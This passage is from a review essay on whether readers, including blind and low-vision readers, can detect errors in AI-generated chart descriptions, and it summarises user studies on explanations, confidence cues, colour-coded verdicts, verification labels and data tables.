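| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted* | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught* | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI behind the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

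The rows with an asterisk are calculated from the published averages. If people accept a share *r* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, they accept 0.7*r* + 0.3*f* of all answers and judge 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *f*) of them correctly. Setting these two expressions equal to the published averages and solving gives *r* and *f*.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but error detection did. People with explanations accepted nearly everything, so they did well when the system was right and badly when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would judge 95% of its answers correctly, compared with 90% for people with the full article. They would still miss about 60% of the errors, but a study that reported only overall accuracy would favour the explanations.

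The explanations were a poor substitute for a verifier, though. The model was prompted to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answers. The result therefore shows what happens when people mistake a one-sided defence for a check. An interface that prompts a model to explain its own chart description could easily have the same effect, but a verifier designed to look for errors might do better.

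For charts, the nearest equivalent of a retrieved passage is a row of the data table or a highlighted mark, though a mark is harder to read. The three groups were similarly accurate on short facts, but on lists and summaries the group with explanations was less accurate than the group with the full article. Statements about the trend of a whole line may pose a similar problem.

Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting information. Their figures therefore describe people who look at this information, which many ordinary readers don't do.

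### Explanations and expressions of certainty

Showing readers arguments for and against an AI's answer may help them judge it better than showing only an argument for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. An AI had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones, calculated from the published precision and recall. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 75% and 58%, while adding arguments for and against it changed them to 68% and 47%.

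Only the two-sided version raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, and those who saw both arguments still judged only 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. The study deliberately left participants unable to verify the answers. A reader with a clear chart is better able to verify them, and may gain more from seeing the values than from reading arguments about them.

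People can react differently to an explanation when only its tone changes. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions, each with a step-by-step rationale. Half the rationales contained a planted flaw, and some ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

| Rationale | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
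| Correct | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 |
| Ends with certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No certainty cue | 91% | 3.97 |
| Ends with doubt | 84% | 3.75 |

The added sentence had at least as large an effect as a flaw in the reasoning. Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only when the participant clicked a button made no significant difference.

These results don't measure whether people caught wrong answers. In the published example, the AI correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed rationale places the city in California before reaching the same conclusion. Someone who rejected that answer because of the flaw would have noticed a real mistake but still made the wrong decision. The study also had no group without rationales, so it can't show whether rationales help overall.

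The effect of certainty probably carries over to charts because it doesn't depend on the subject. When a verifier adds "I am confident that" to "visits peaked in 2023", it gives the reader no more evidence. Explanations may be more useful if they show separate steps, which several participants wanted so that they could find the one that went wrong. For the library chart, a step such as "highest value since 2020: 110 in 2023" would show that 2019 was left out.

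### Colouring phrases by their truth score

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, tested a more compact kind of judgment, a score for how well each part of a text agrees with its source. They compared three styles:

- Colour the whole text on a scale from red (0) to green (1).
- Colour only the parts that score below a threshold.
- Add coloured underlines and print the numerical scores.

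Each style came in two versions, one that scored whole phrases and one that scored single terms. In the first experiment, 104 IBM employees saw an answer about Beyoncé's films beside a source text they had to assume was accurate. About half of the answer was wrong. In the second experiment, another 104 employees saw a medical question and a question about human resources. Participants rated each design from 1 to 7.

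| Design | Trust, experiments 1 and 2 | Ease of checking, experiments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | 2.63, 2.75 | 4.29, 4.81 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31, 3.67 | 4.74, 5.03 |
| Low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22, 3.38 | 4.53, 4.58 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21, 3.55 | 4.38, 4.51 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62, 3.34 | 4.72, 4.23 |
| Low-scoring terms coloured | 3.49, 3.18 | 4.88, 4.44 |
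| Terms with numbers | 3.54, 2.94 | 4.32, 3.57 |

Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase. It significantly raised trust in both experiments but made checking feel significantly easier only in the first. Numbers on single terms made checking feel much harder in the second experiment, which had more terms to mark.

The study by Do and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra trust was deserved. Participants rated how much they trusted the AI system that had generated the response. Every design showed the same partly wrong response, so the colours raised trust without making the response more accurate. Participants may have counted the colouring as part of the system. More trust would then make sense, because a system that marks its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. The ratings can't show whether participants saw it that way. Average trust also stayed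 below the middle of the scale, so the colours didn't make participants highly trusting.

In an exploratory comparison, people who had first rated the answer as inaccurate trusted the system more after seeing the colours, while those who had rated it as accurate trusted it less. This seems to support the idea that colours bring trust into line with accuracy, but high and low first ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate something again. Everyone also saw the unmarked text first, so they had had more time to compare the text with the source by the time they rated the other designs.

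The study didn't test whether participants found more errors, and Do and colleagues assumed that the scores were reliable. In the second experiment, a program calculated the scores by measuring how close the faulty response was in meaning to a correct version, which a real verifier wouldn't have. Such measures can rate "rose" and "fell" as similar because the words occur in similar contexts, which would be a serious weakness for chart descriptions.

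In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), search results helped people detect a language model's false statements, but people also rated the model lower. This gives developers a reason to avoid designs that expose more errors, since those designs can make their product look worse.

### More attention to doubtful quotations

Coloured marks may still be worthwhile if they direct readers to the evidence. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. One version showed quotations as plain text with numbered badges that linked to the documents. The other also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched its source, and a click opened the document at the quoted passage.

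| Average per participant | Plain quotations | Coloured quotations | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over badges or underlines | 3.46 | 21.35 | Yes |
| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | No |
| Source views under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | Yes |

The sixfold rise in hovers overstates the change in behaviour. Of the 555 hovers in the coloured version, 525 were over underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers over the badges fell from about 90 to 30. Yellow and red underlines received 3.24 hovers each, compared with 0.86 for green ones, which is better evidence that the colours guided attention. Xu and colleagues didn't measure error detection, so the study doesn't show whether the colours helped people catch more false quotations.

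The system flagged 84 of 1,340 quotations, and a later check found that 79 of these were wrong, including 37 that the AI had made up. The check didn't cover the 1,256 green quotations, so the number of errors the system missed is unknown. The higher trust may have been justified, but these figures can't establish that.

Quotations are also easier to verify than chart descriptions because a program can search the source for the same words, whereas a chart seldom contains a sentence to match. Matching only the numbers would have the same weakness as SymGen's links, since a correct value can appear in a false sentence.

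### General warnings and counts of verified claims

A warning that covers all AI output doesn't identify which sentence to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which such a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source but didn't reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises research in which general warnings made true news headlines, as well as false ones, seem less accurate.

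In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a general label with a more specific signal. The 81 participants each read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. One text had no label, one had a banner labeling it as AI-written, and one had a sidebar that listed sources and a count of verified claims, such as "5/5". Some texts were accurate and others were polished fabrications. Participants rated how factual each text was on a scale from 0 to 10.

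| Display | Accurate texts | Fabricated texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Verified-claims count | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

Without a label, people couldn't tell the accurate texts from the fabricated ones. The count separated the two by far the most, but it was always right because the researchers had assigned high counts to the accurate texts and null counts to the fabricated ones. They call the result an upper bound. Each combination of display and accuracy also used only one or two of the topics, so some of the differences may come from the texts themselves.

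The team separately tested its automatic scoring method on 200 AI answers, 41 of which a language model had judged to contain hallucinations. Given a random sound answer and a random hallucinated one, the method scores the sound one better about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. People's ratings changed a lot in response to the display, and they might change just as much if the display were wrong. Zhang and colleagues say false high scores should be studied next.

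A total is also less useful for a chart description that mixes true and false statements. For the library description, an accurate display would read "2/5". The reader would know that something was wrong but not which sentences to doubt. They also wouldn't know that two of the three failed statements are contradicted and the other is only unsupported.

### What a "supported" label leaves out

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that readers who see a "supported" label, even a correct one, may not ask how the source supports the claim. In their example, a company report gives total revenue of $847.2 million. An AI answer could repeat the figure, round it or drop the word "total", and a simple check would pass all three versions. If a user asks whether the company is doing well, the answer also depends on a judgement about what counts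 as doing well.

They propose labels for different kinds of support, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction, and inference that depends on extra assumptions. The same idea applies to these statements about the library, all of which could receive a plain "supported":

- "The library had 110,000 visits in 2023" repeats one value.
- "Visits ended 12.5% below their 2019 level" requires a calculation from two values.
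- "Visits rose by 75% between 2020 and 2024" is also a correct calculation, but the low starting year makes it misleading.
- "Visits have largely recovered" depends on how much of a rise counts as a recovery.

This is an argument, not an experimental result. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that people might apply such categories inconsistently and that too many categories would confuse readers.

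One could reply that few readers have time to investigate each sentence, so a simple label is better than a detailed explanation they won't read. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users rarely verify output systematically and often trust it instead when under time pressure. Some professionals in Xu and colleagues' study also said that lack of time had limited their checking. Even FYI's participants, whose task was to check facts, needed about four minutes per verdict.

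Sarkar and colleagues agree that readers rarely have the time, expertise or motivation to audit everything, and see this as a reason to show where scrutiny is most needed. These limits justify short labels, but not necessarily a plain "supported". The label "Calculated from 2020 and 2024" takes a second to read and shows a hurried reader which years to question. This matters more when the verifier is wrong, because a label that names the years at least shows what the program compared, while a plain "supported" gives no clue to the mistake.

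### What an unmarked false sentence signals

Many verifiers mark only the sentences that seem wrong. If they miss a false sentence, it looks the same as a true one, and the warnings elsewhere may make it more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate, because people took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked them. According to MIT News, the two experiments had 6,739 participants, and adding "Verified" tags to true headlines removed the problem.

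If the verifier is good, readers are partly right to trust unmarked statements. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 statements are false, and the verifier finds 88% of the false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. Only about 0.6% of the unmarked statements are then false, compared with 5% of all statements before checking. How much a missing mark should reassure readers depends on how many errors the verifier misses, which they usually don't know.

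The table shows what happens with weaker verifiers, assuming that a reader would catch 25 of the 50 errors without help, whichever errors the verifier finds, and would accept every correct flag.

| Errors the verifier finds | Unmarked statements that are false | Caught if the reader checks only flagged statements | Caught if the reader checks all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.6% | 44 | 47 |
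| 50% | 2.6% | 25 | about 38 |
| 34% | 3.4% | 17 | about 34 |
| 0% | 5.0% | 0 | 25 |

Readers who stop checking the statements a verifier leaves unmarked still catch more errors with the best verifier than they would alone. With a verifier that finds 34% of errors, as ChaTS-Critic did on the summaries it had selected, they catch fewer than they would without help.

There is some evidence that people check less when they have an AI's help. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), participants looked for visual defects in games. When the AI had missed a defect, they were right 24.6% of the time with its help and 34.8% without it. When they also received detailed information to guide their judgment, they were right 35.7% of the time. The task involved inspecting images, so in that respect it is closer to reading charts than the studies of text are.

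An older experiment with Microsoft Word supports the same conclusion. CBS News reported that 33 students proofread a business letter, about half of them with the program's underlines switched on. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, students with high verbal test scores made an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it. Students with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. The groups were tiny, but the high scorers seem to have lost most of their advantage when they used the software.

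Verifiers also miss some kinds of error more than others. For example, EmphasisChecker and Aletheia would both fail to flag "They then rose every year to 2024". The last row of the table applies to errors of that kind, however well the tool performs on average.

"Verified" tags in chart descriptions would distinguish tested statements from untested ones, but they would not solve this problem, because every false statement that passed the test would also be tagged "verified". A short account of the test would be safer. Beside "They then rose every year to 2024", the interface could print "2024 is higher than 2020", which is true and visibly weaker than the sentence. Beside "Longer opening hours drove the recovery", it could print "no data on opening hours".

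## What can readers do who cannot see the chart?

Linked highlighting and coloured verdicts work only for people who can see them. A screen reader can speak only a chart image's alt text, so a blind reader hears no difference when five of the library's six points fade. Highlighting can also fail readers with low vision, because faded marks are even harder to make out and a magnified screen may show only part of the chart at a time. Many blind and low-vision readers have only the generated description to rely on.

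*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi et al., 2024), a study with 26 blind people, found that participants check AI descriptions by trying a tool on familiar things, using their other senses, asking sighted people and switching between apps. A reader can feel whether a bottle is square, but would need a tactile version of the chart to check by touch whether library visits peaked in 2023.

### Compelled reliance

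Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, use the term "compelled reliance" for situations in which people have no reasonable alternative to trusting a model completely. They point out that trust can be the sensible choice. If 95 of 100 statements are true and the reader can't tell which, the reader accepts all 100, because rejecting them all would mean losing 95 true statements to avoid five false ones.

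They call the lack of any means to check "verification disability". The term follows the social model of disability, which locates barriers in a person's surroundings, not in the body. A sighted manager who receives only an automated summary of a chart can't check it either, but can usually ask for the chart.

### A chart passed from model to model

Elavsky and Bearfield demonstrated the danger with a version of the telephone game. A model described a chart, and a new chat drew a chart from that description alone. Another chat then described the new chart, and so on, for two redrawings in total. They ran the game with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Claude Sonnet 4, separately and in combination, and reported the two single-model runs in detail.

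Elavsky's original 2017 chart shows yearly losses from five kinds of theft in the United States. One is wage theft, in which employers illegally withhold pay. Its label is ">19" because the source gave only a lower bound.

| Loss in billions of dollars | Original | ChatGPT's last description in the chain | Claude's last description in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Car theft | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
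| Burglary | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Larceny | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Wage theft | More than 19 | 19.1 | 19 |

Both models turned the lower bound into an exact figure. Claude also gave the other values less precisely, probably because its redrawn chart had no numbers on the bars. Neither model's first description mentioned that the original bars hang downwards to suggest loss, and ChatGPT pointed this out only when the researchers challenged it. The chart misprints the abbreviation of one source, the Economic Policy Institute, as "EPF", and both models named an "Economic Policy Foundation" when the researchers finally asked for a description for a blind reader.

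Challenging the model wasn't a reliable check either. Claude's first description had all five amounts right. When the researchers objected that it was inaccurate, Claude replied that the wage-theft bar ran off the edge of the picture, then dropped this claim after another objection. It also asked them to point out its mistakes. They answered that they were blind, and it eventually listed uncertainties, including whether the picture was a bar chart. A blind reader could not tell which of these changes were corrections.

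Listeners can catch some errors without the chart by checking whether a description contradicts itself. In one description from the transcripts, Claude wrote that wage theft costs more than triple the other four crimes combined, and later that it exceeds them by more than 40%. The amounts it gave were 19 for wage theft and 13.5 for the others, so the second statement is right and the first is wrong. This check cannot catch wrong numbers that are consistent with each other.

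Elavsky and Bearfield say they were deliberately eliciting failures, not running a controlled experiment. With one chart and two models, they can't show how often such errors occur. The chain also gives errors more chances to build up than a single description does, and both models reported the amounts correctly the first time. But the demonstration shows that some losses are permanent, since nobody who reads "19.1" can recover the lower bound. Such losses can also happen outside the game, because charts often circulate as images without their original descriptions, and each new site may generate a new description.

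### Who is responsible for errors

When a person writes a harmful description, readers can hold the author or the author's employer to account. When the text is generated, Elavsky and Bearfield consider model developers, toolmakers and users, such as publishers, all partly responsible. They conjecture that authors who feel less responsible will take less care.

They suggest that authors sometimes write descriptions themselves, because authors know why they made the chart. Elavsky wanted to draw attention to the lack of data on wage theft, which the models could not have known. But many authors write no description at all. *Automated German Alt Text Generation for News Charts* (Vannini, Locher and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 55.5% of the million most-visited web pages lacked alt text for images in 2025. The European Accessibility Act has required digital media providers to supply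 text alternatives since June 2025. A newspaper that publishes charts every day may find automatic generation the only practical way to comply, but it can still have someone check the text.

### Alt text for a newspaper's charts

Vannini and colleagues tested automatic alt text for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Swiss daily. The newspaper supplied 168 charts with their data, of which 150 were line, bar or stacked bar charts. The team wrote reference alt texts for 41 of these by revising GPT-5.1 drafts with a language expert and five visually impaired people. They used 14 of the texts as examples in the prompts and kept the other 27 charts as the test set.

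Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received each chart's image, its data and detailed instructions. The instructions banned causal explanations, which should prevent sentences like "Longer opening hours drove the recovery". They also limited trend descriptions to the German verbs for "rise" and "fall", which excluded verbs like "plunged".

The model described each test chart ten times, and a program measured how close the results were in meaning to the reference texts. They were generally closer for simple charts than for complex ones. The generated texts were longer than the references. Basic details such as the chart type hardly changed across runs, but overviews and long descriptions varied more.

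Five visually impaired people rated generated alt texts for 12 charts on clarity, conciseness, neutrality and whether they seemed complete. The scores were generally high, but participants objected to ambiguous references, long runs of numbers and wording that assumed they could look back at the chart.

They did not rate correctness, because the researchers considered that impossible without seeing the chart and its data. OpenAI's o4-mini did rate it, but the published results cover only the criteria that people also rated. The study is therefore evidence that the texts were usable, but not that they were true. Leaving out correctness also seems too cautious, because blind people can check many statements against a table of values, and the team's own alt-text format includes one.

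### Can clarity or consistency indicate accuracy?

The statement "They peaked in 2023" is clear, concise and neutral, but false. Clarity helps a reader work out what to check, but a wrong value can be written as clearly as a right one. A text can also seem complete because the reader doesn't know what it leaves out.

Confident wording can mislead readers. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports that one participant found a chart description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps". The chart, which counted references to alcohol on Taylor Swift's albums, was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

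Consistency between runs is slightly more informative. If one run puts the library's peak in 2019 and another in 2023, at least one is wrong. But if ten runs all gave 2023, they would score high on the similarity measure even if that year were wrong.

### Listening to the data table

A screen reader could read out the library's data as: "2019, 120. 2020, 60. 2021, 75. 2022, 90. 2023, 110. 2024, 105." A listener can test "They peaked in 2023" by remembering the 120 from the first row and comparing it with the 110 for 2023. The last two rows show that visits did not rise every year. The listener has to do a calculation to confirm the 12.5% shortfall. The table has no column for opening hours, so it can't support the claim about them.

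Nobody can remember all the values in a table with hundreds of rows. If the reader can sort the table by visits, the highest value comes first, and the reader again needs only one row to check a claim about the peak. Trends are harder to follow by ear because the listener has to keep comparing each value with the one before.

Vannini and colleagues cite earlier research in which visually impaired people gave high priority to a data table. Nobody seems to have measured how many false statements blind readers catch when they use one.

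The table also has to come from the chart's author, because a table that a model extracts from the image may contain misread values. Even the author's table may differ from the chart. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* describes a scatterplot whose source table has 344 rows, one for each penguin. Two penguins lacked measurements, so the chart shows only 342. Two models correctly reported 342, but a reader who counted the rows would have thought the models were wrong.

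### Exploring the chart by keyboard and sound

MIT CSAIL's *Olli* software turns an existing chart into text that a reader can move through with the keyboard, from a general description down to single values. In the library example, one part of this text might group the years by number of visits. A reader could open the group from 100,000 to 120,000, find 2019, 2023 and 2024, and check the peak without listening to the other years.

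Gorniak, Wei and colleagues (2023) combined this structure with a chatbot in *VizAbility* and tried it with six blind or low-vision people. One participant liked how the structure grouped 172 countries by vaccination rate, but found it cumbersome for a chart with over 170 values and would have preferred a simple table, especially for smaller datasets. After exploring the structure alone, two of the six could identify only what the axes showed. The structure may therefore be better for checking particular values than for checking an overall trend.

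Sound can convey the shape of a line by giving higher values a higher pitch. Suppose 60,000 visits sound at 220 hertz and 120,000 at 880, with values in between spaced evenly. The 2023 note is then 770 hertz and the 2024 note 715, a drop of a little over a semitone. A careful listener could hear that visits fell in the last year and that the first note was the highest, but could not confirm the figure "12.5%". Gorniak and colleagues note that sound gives a quick overview but conveys exact values poorly and may not work well with several lines.

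*MAIDR* (2024) presents a system that combines sound with text and braille, and reports that it helped 11 blind participants interpret charts accurately. The study did not test whether they could check AI-written text. A follow-up by Seo, Kamath and colleagues, *MAIDR Meets AI* (2024), came closer to testing this. According to a published summary, its eight participants compared a chatbot's answers about box plots with what they heard, and those with stronger data skills were better at detecting errors.

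### Putting questions to the data

A chatbot that calculates its answers from the underlying data can check a description without repeating a misreading of the image. VizAbility is one such chatbot. When GPT-4 graded answers to questions that blind people had asked about charts, it rated 62% of VizAbility's answers "very good", compared with 30% for GPT-4V, which had only the image. VizAbility did badly on questions that couldn't be answered from the data. When asked which country had the fewest vaccinations, it named Burundi, although the chart gave vaccinations only as a percentage of each country's population.

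It also shows the user whether an answer came from the data or the web. One participant asked what "temporal polarity" meant on a chart of temperatures and got a definition from linguistics. The source note helped her see what had gone wrong, and she rephrased the question.

Readers still have to know what to ask. If they ask how many people visited the library in 2023, the correct answer, 110,000, doesn't expose the false peak. They have to ask which year had the most visits. *Touching or Chatting* (He, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns from 12 blind and low-vision people who used a chatbot with access to the data. One said that people who don't know what to ask are "gonna be lost".

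Participants in that study learned one unfamiliar chart type with a 3D-printed model and another without. Eleven of the 12 preferred having the model, and many said it helped them ask better questions. But they answered 62.5% of the questions about a new dataset correctly in both conditions.

### Comparing several descriptions

Readers who have neither the data nor an accessible version of the chart can still ask several models to describe the image. Chen and colleagues tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people and nine images, including a map and charts. Participants received one description, a list of nine from three models, or a summary that combined the nine and marked disagreements. They had up to four minutes per image to name unreliable claims.

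| Total over 45 trials per format | One description | List of nine | Combined summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

This is the best direct evidence that people can find errors in AI descriptions without seeing the image. However, nine descriptions probably contain more false claims than one, which may explain part of the increase. Chen and colleagues also didn't report what share of the false claims people caught.

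In the two formats with several descriptions, participants based almost all their flags on disagreements between the descriptions. This led to some false alarms. One participant, for example, doubted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it, though the others had not contradicted it.

Agreement between models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models judge whether statements are true, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of statements and both right about 81%. About 1.2% of the verdicts they agree on will then be wrong. If both are wrong about 5% of statements, perhaps because they misread the same unlabelled points, that share rises to about 5.6%.

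*Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) recommends comparing descriptions from different models and consulting colleagues. When the underlying code is missing, it treats AI descriptions only as a first-pass aid. Comparing descriptions first can save a colleague time, because the reader can then ask a specific question, such as whether the highest point is in 2019 or 2023.
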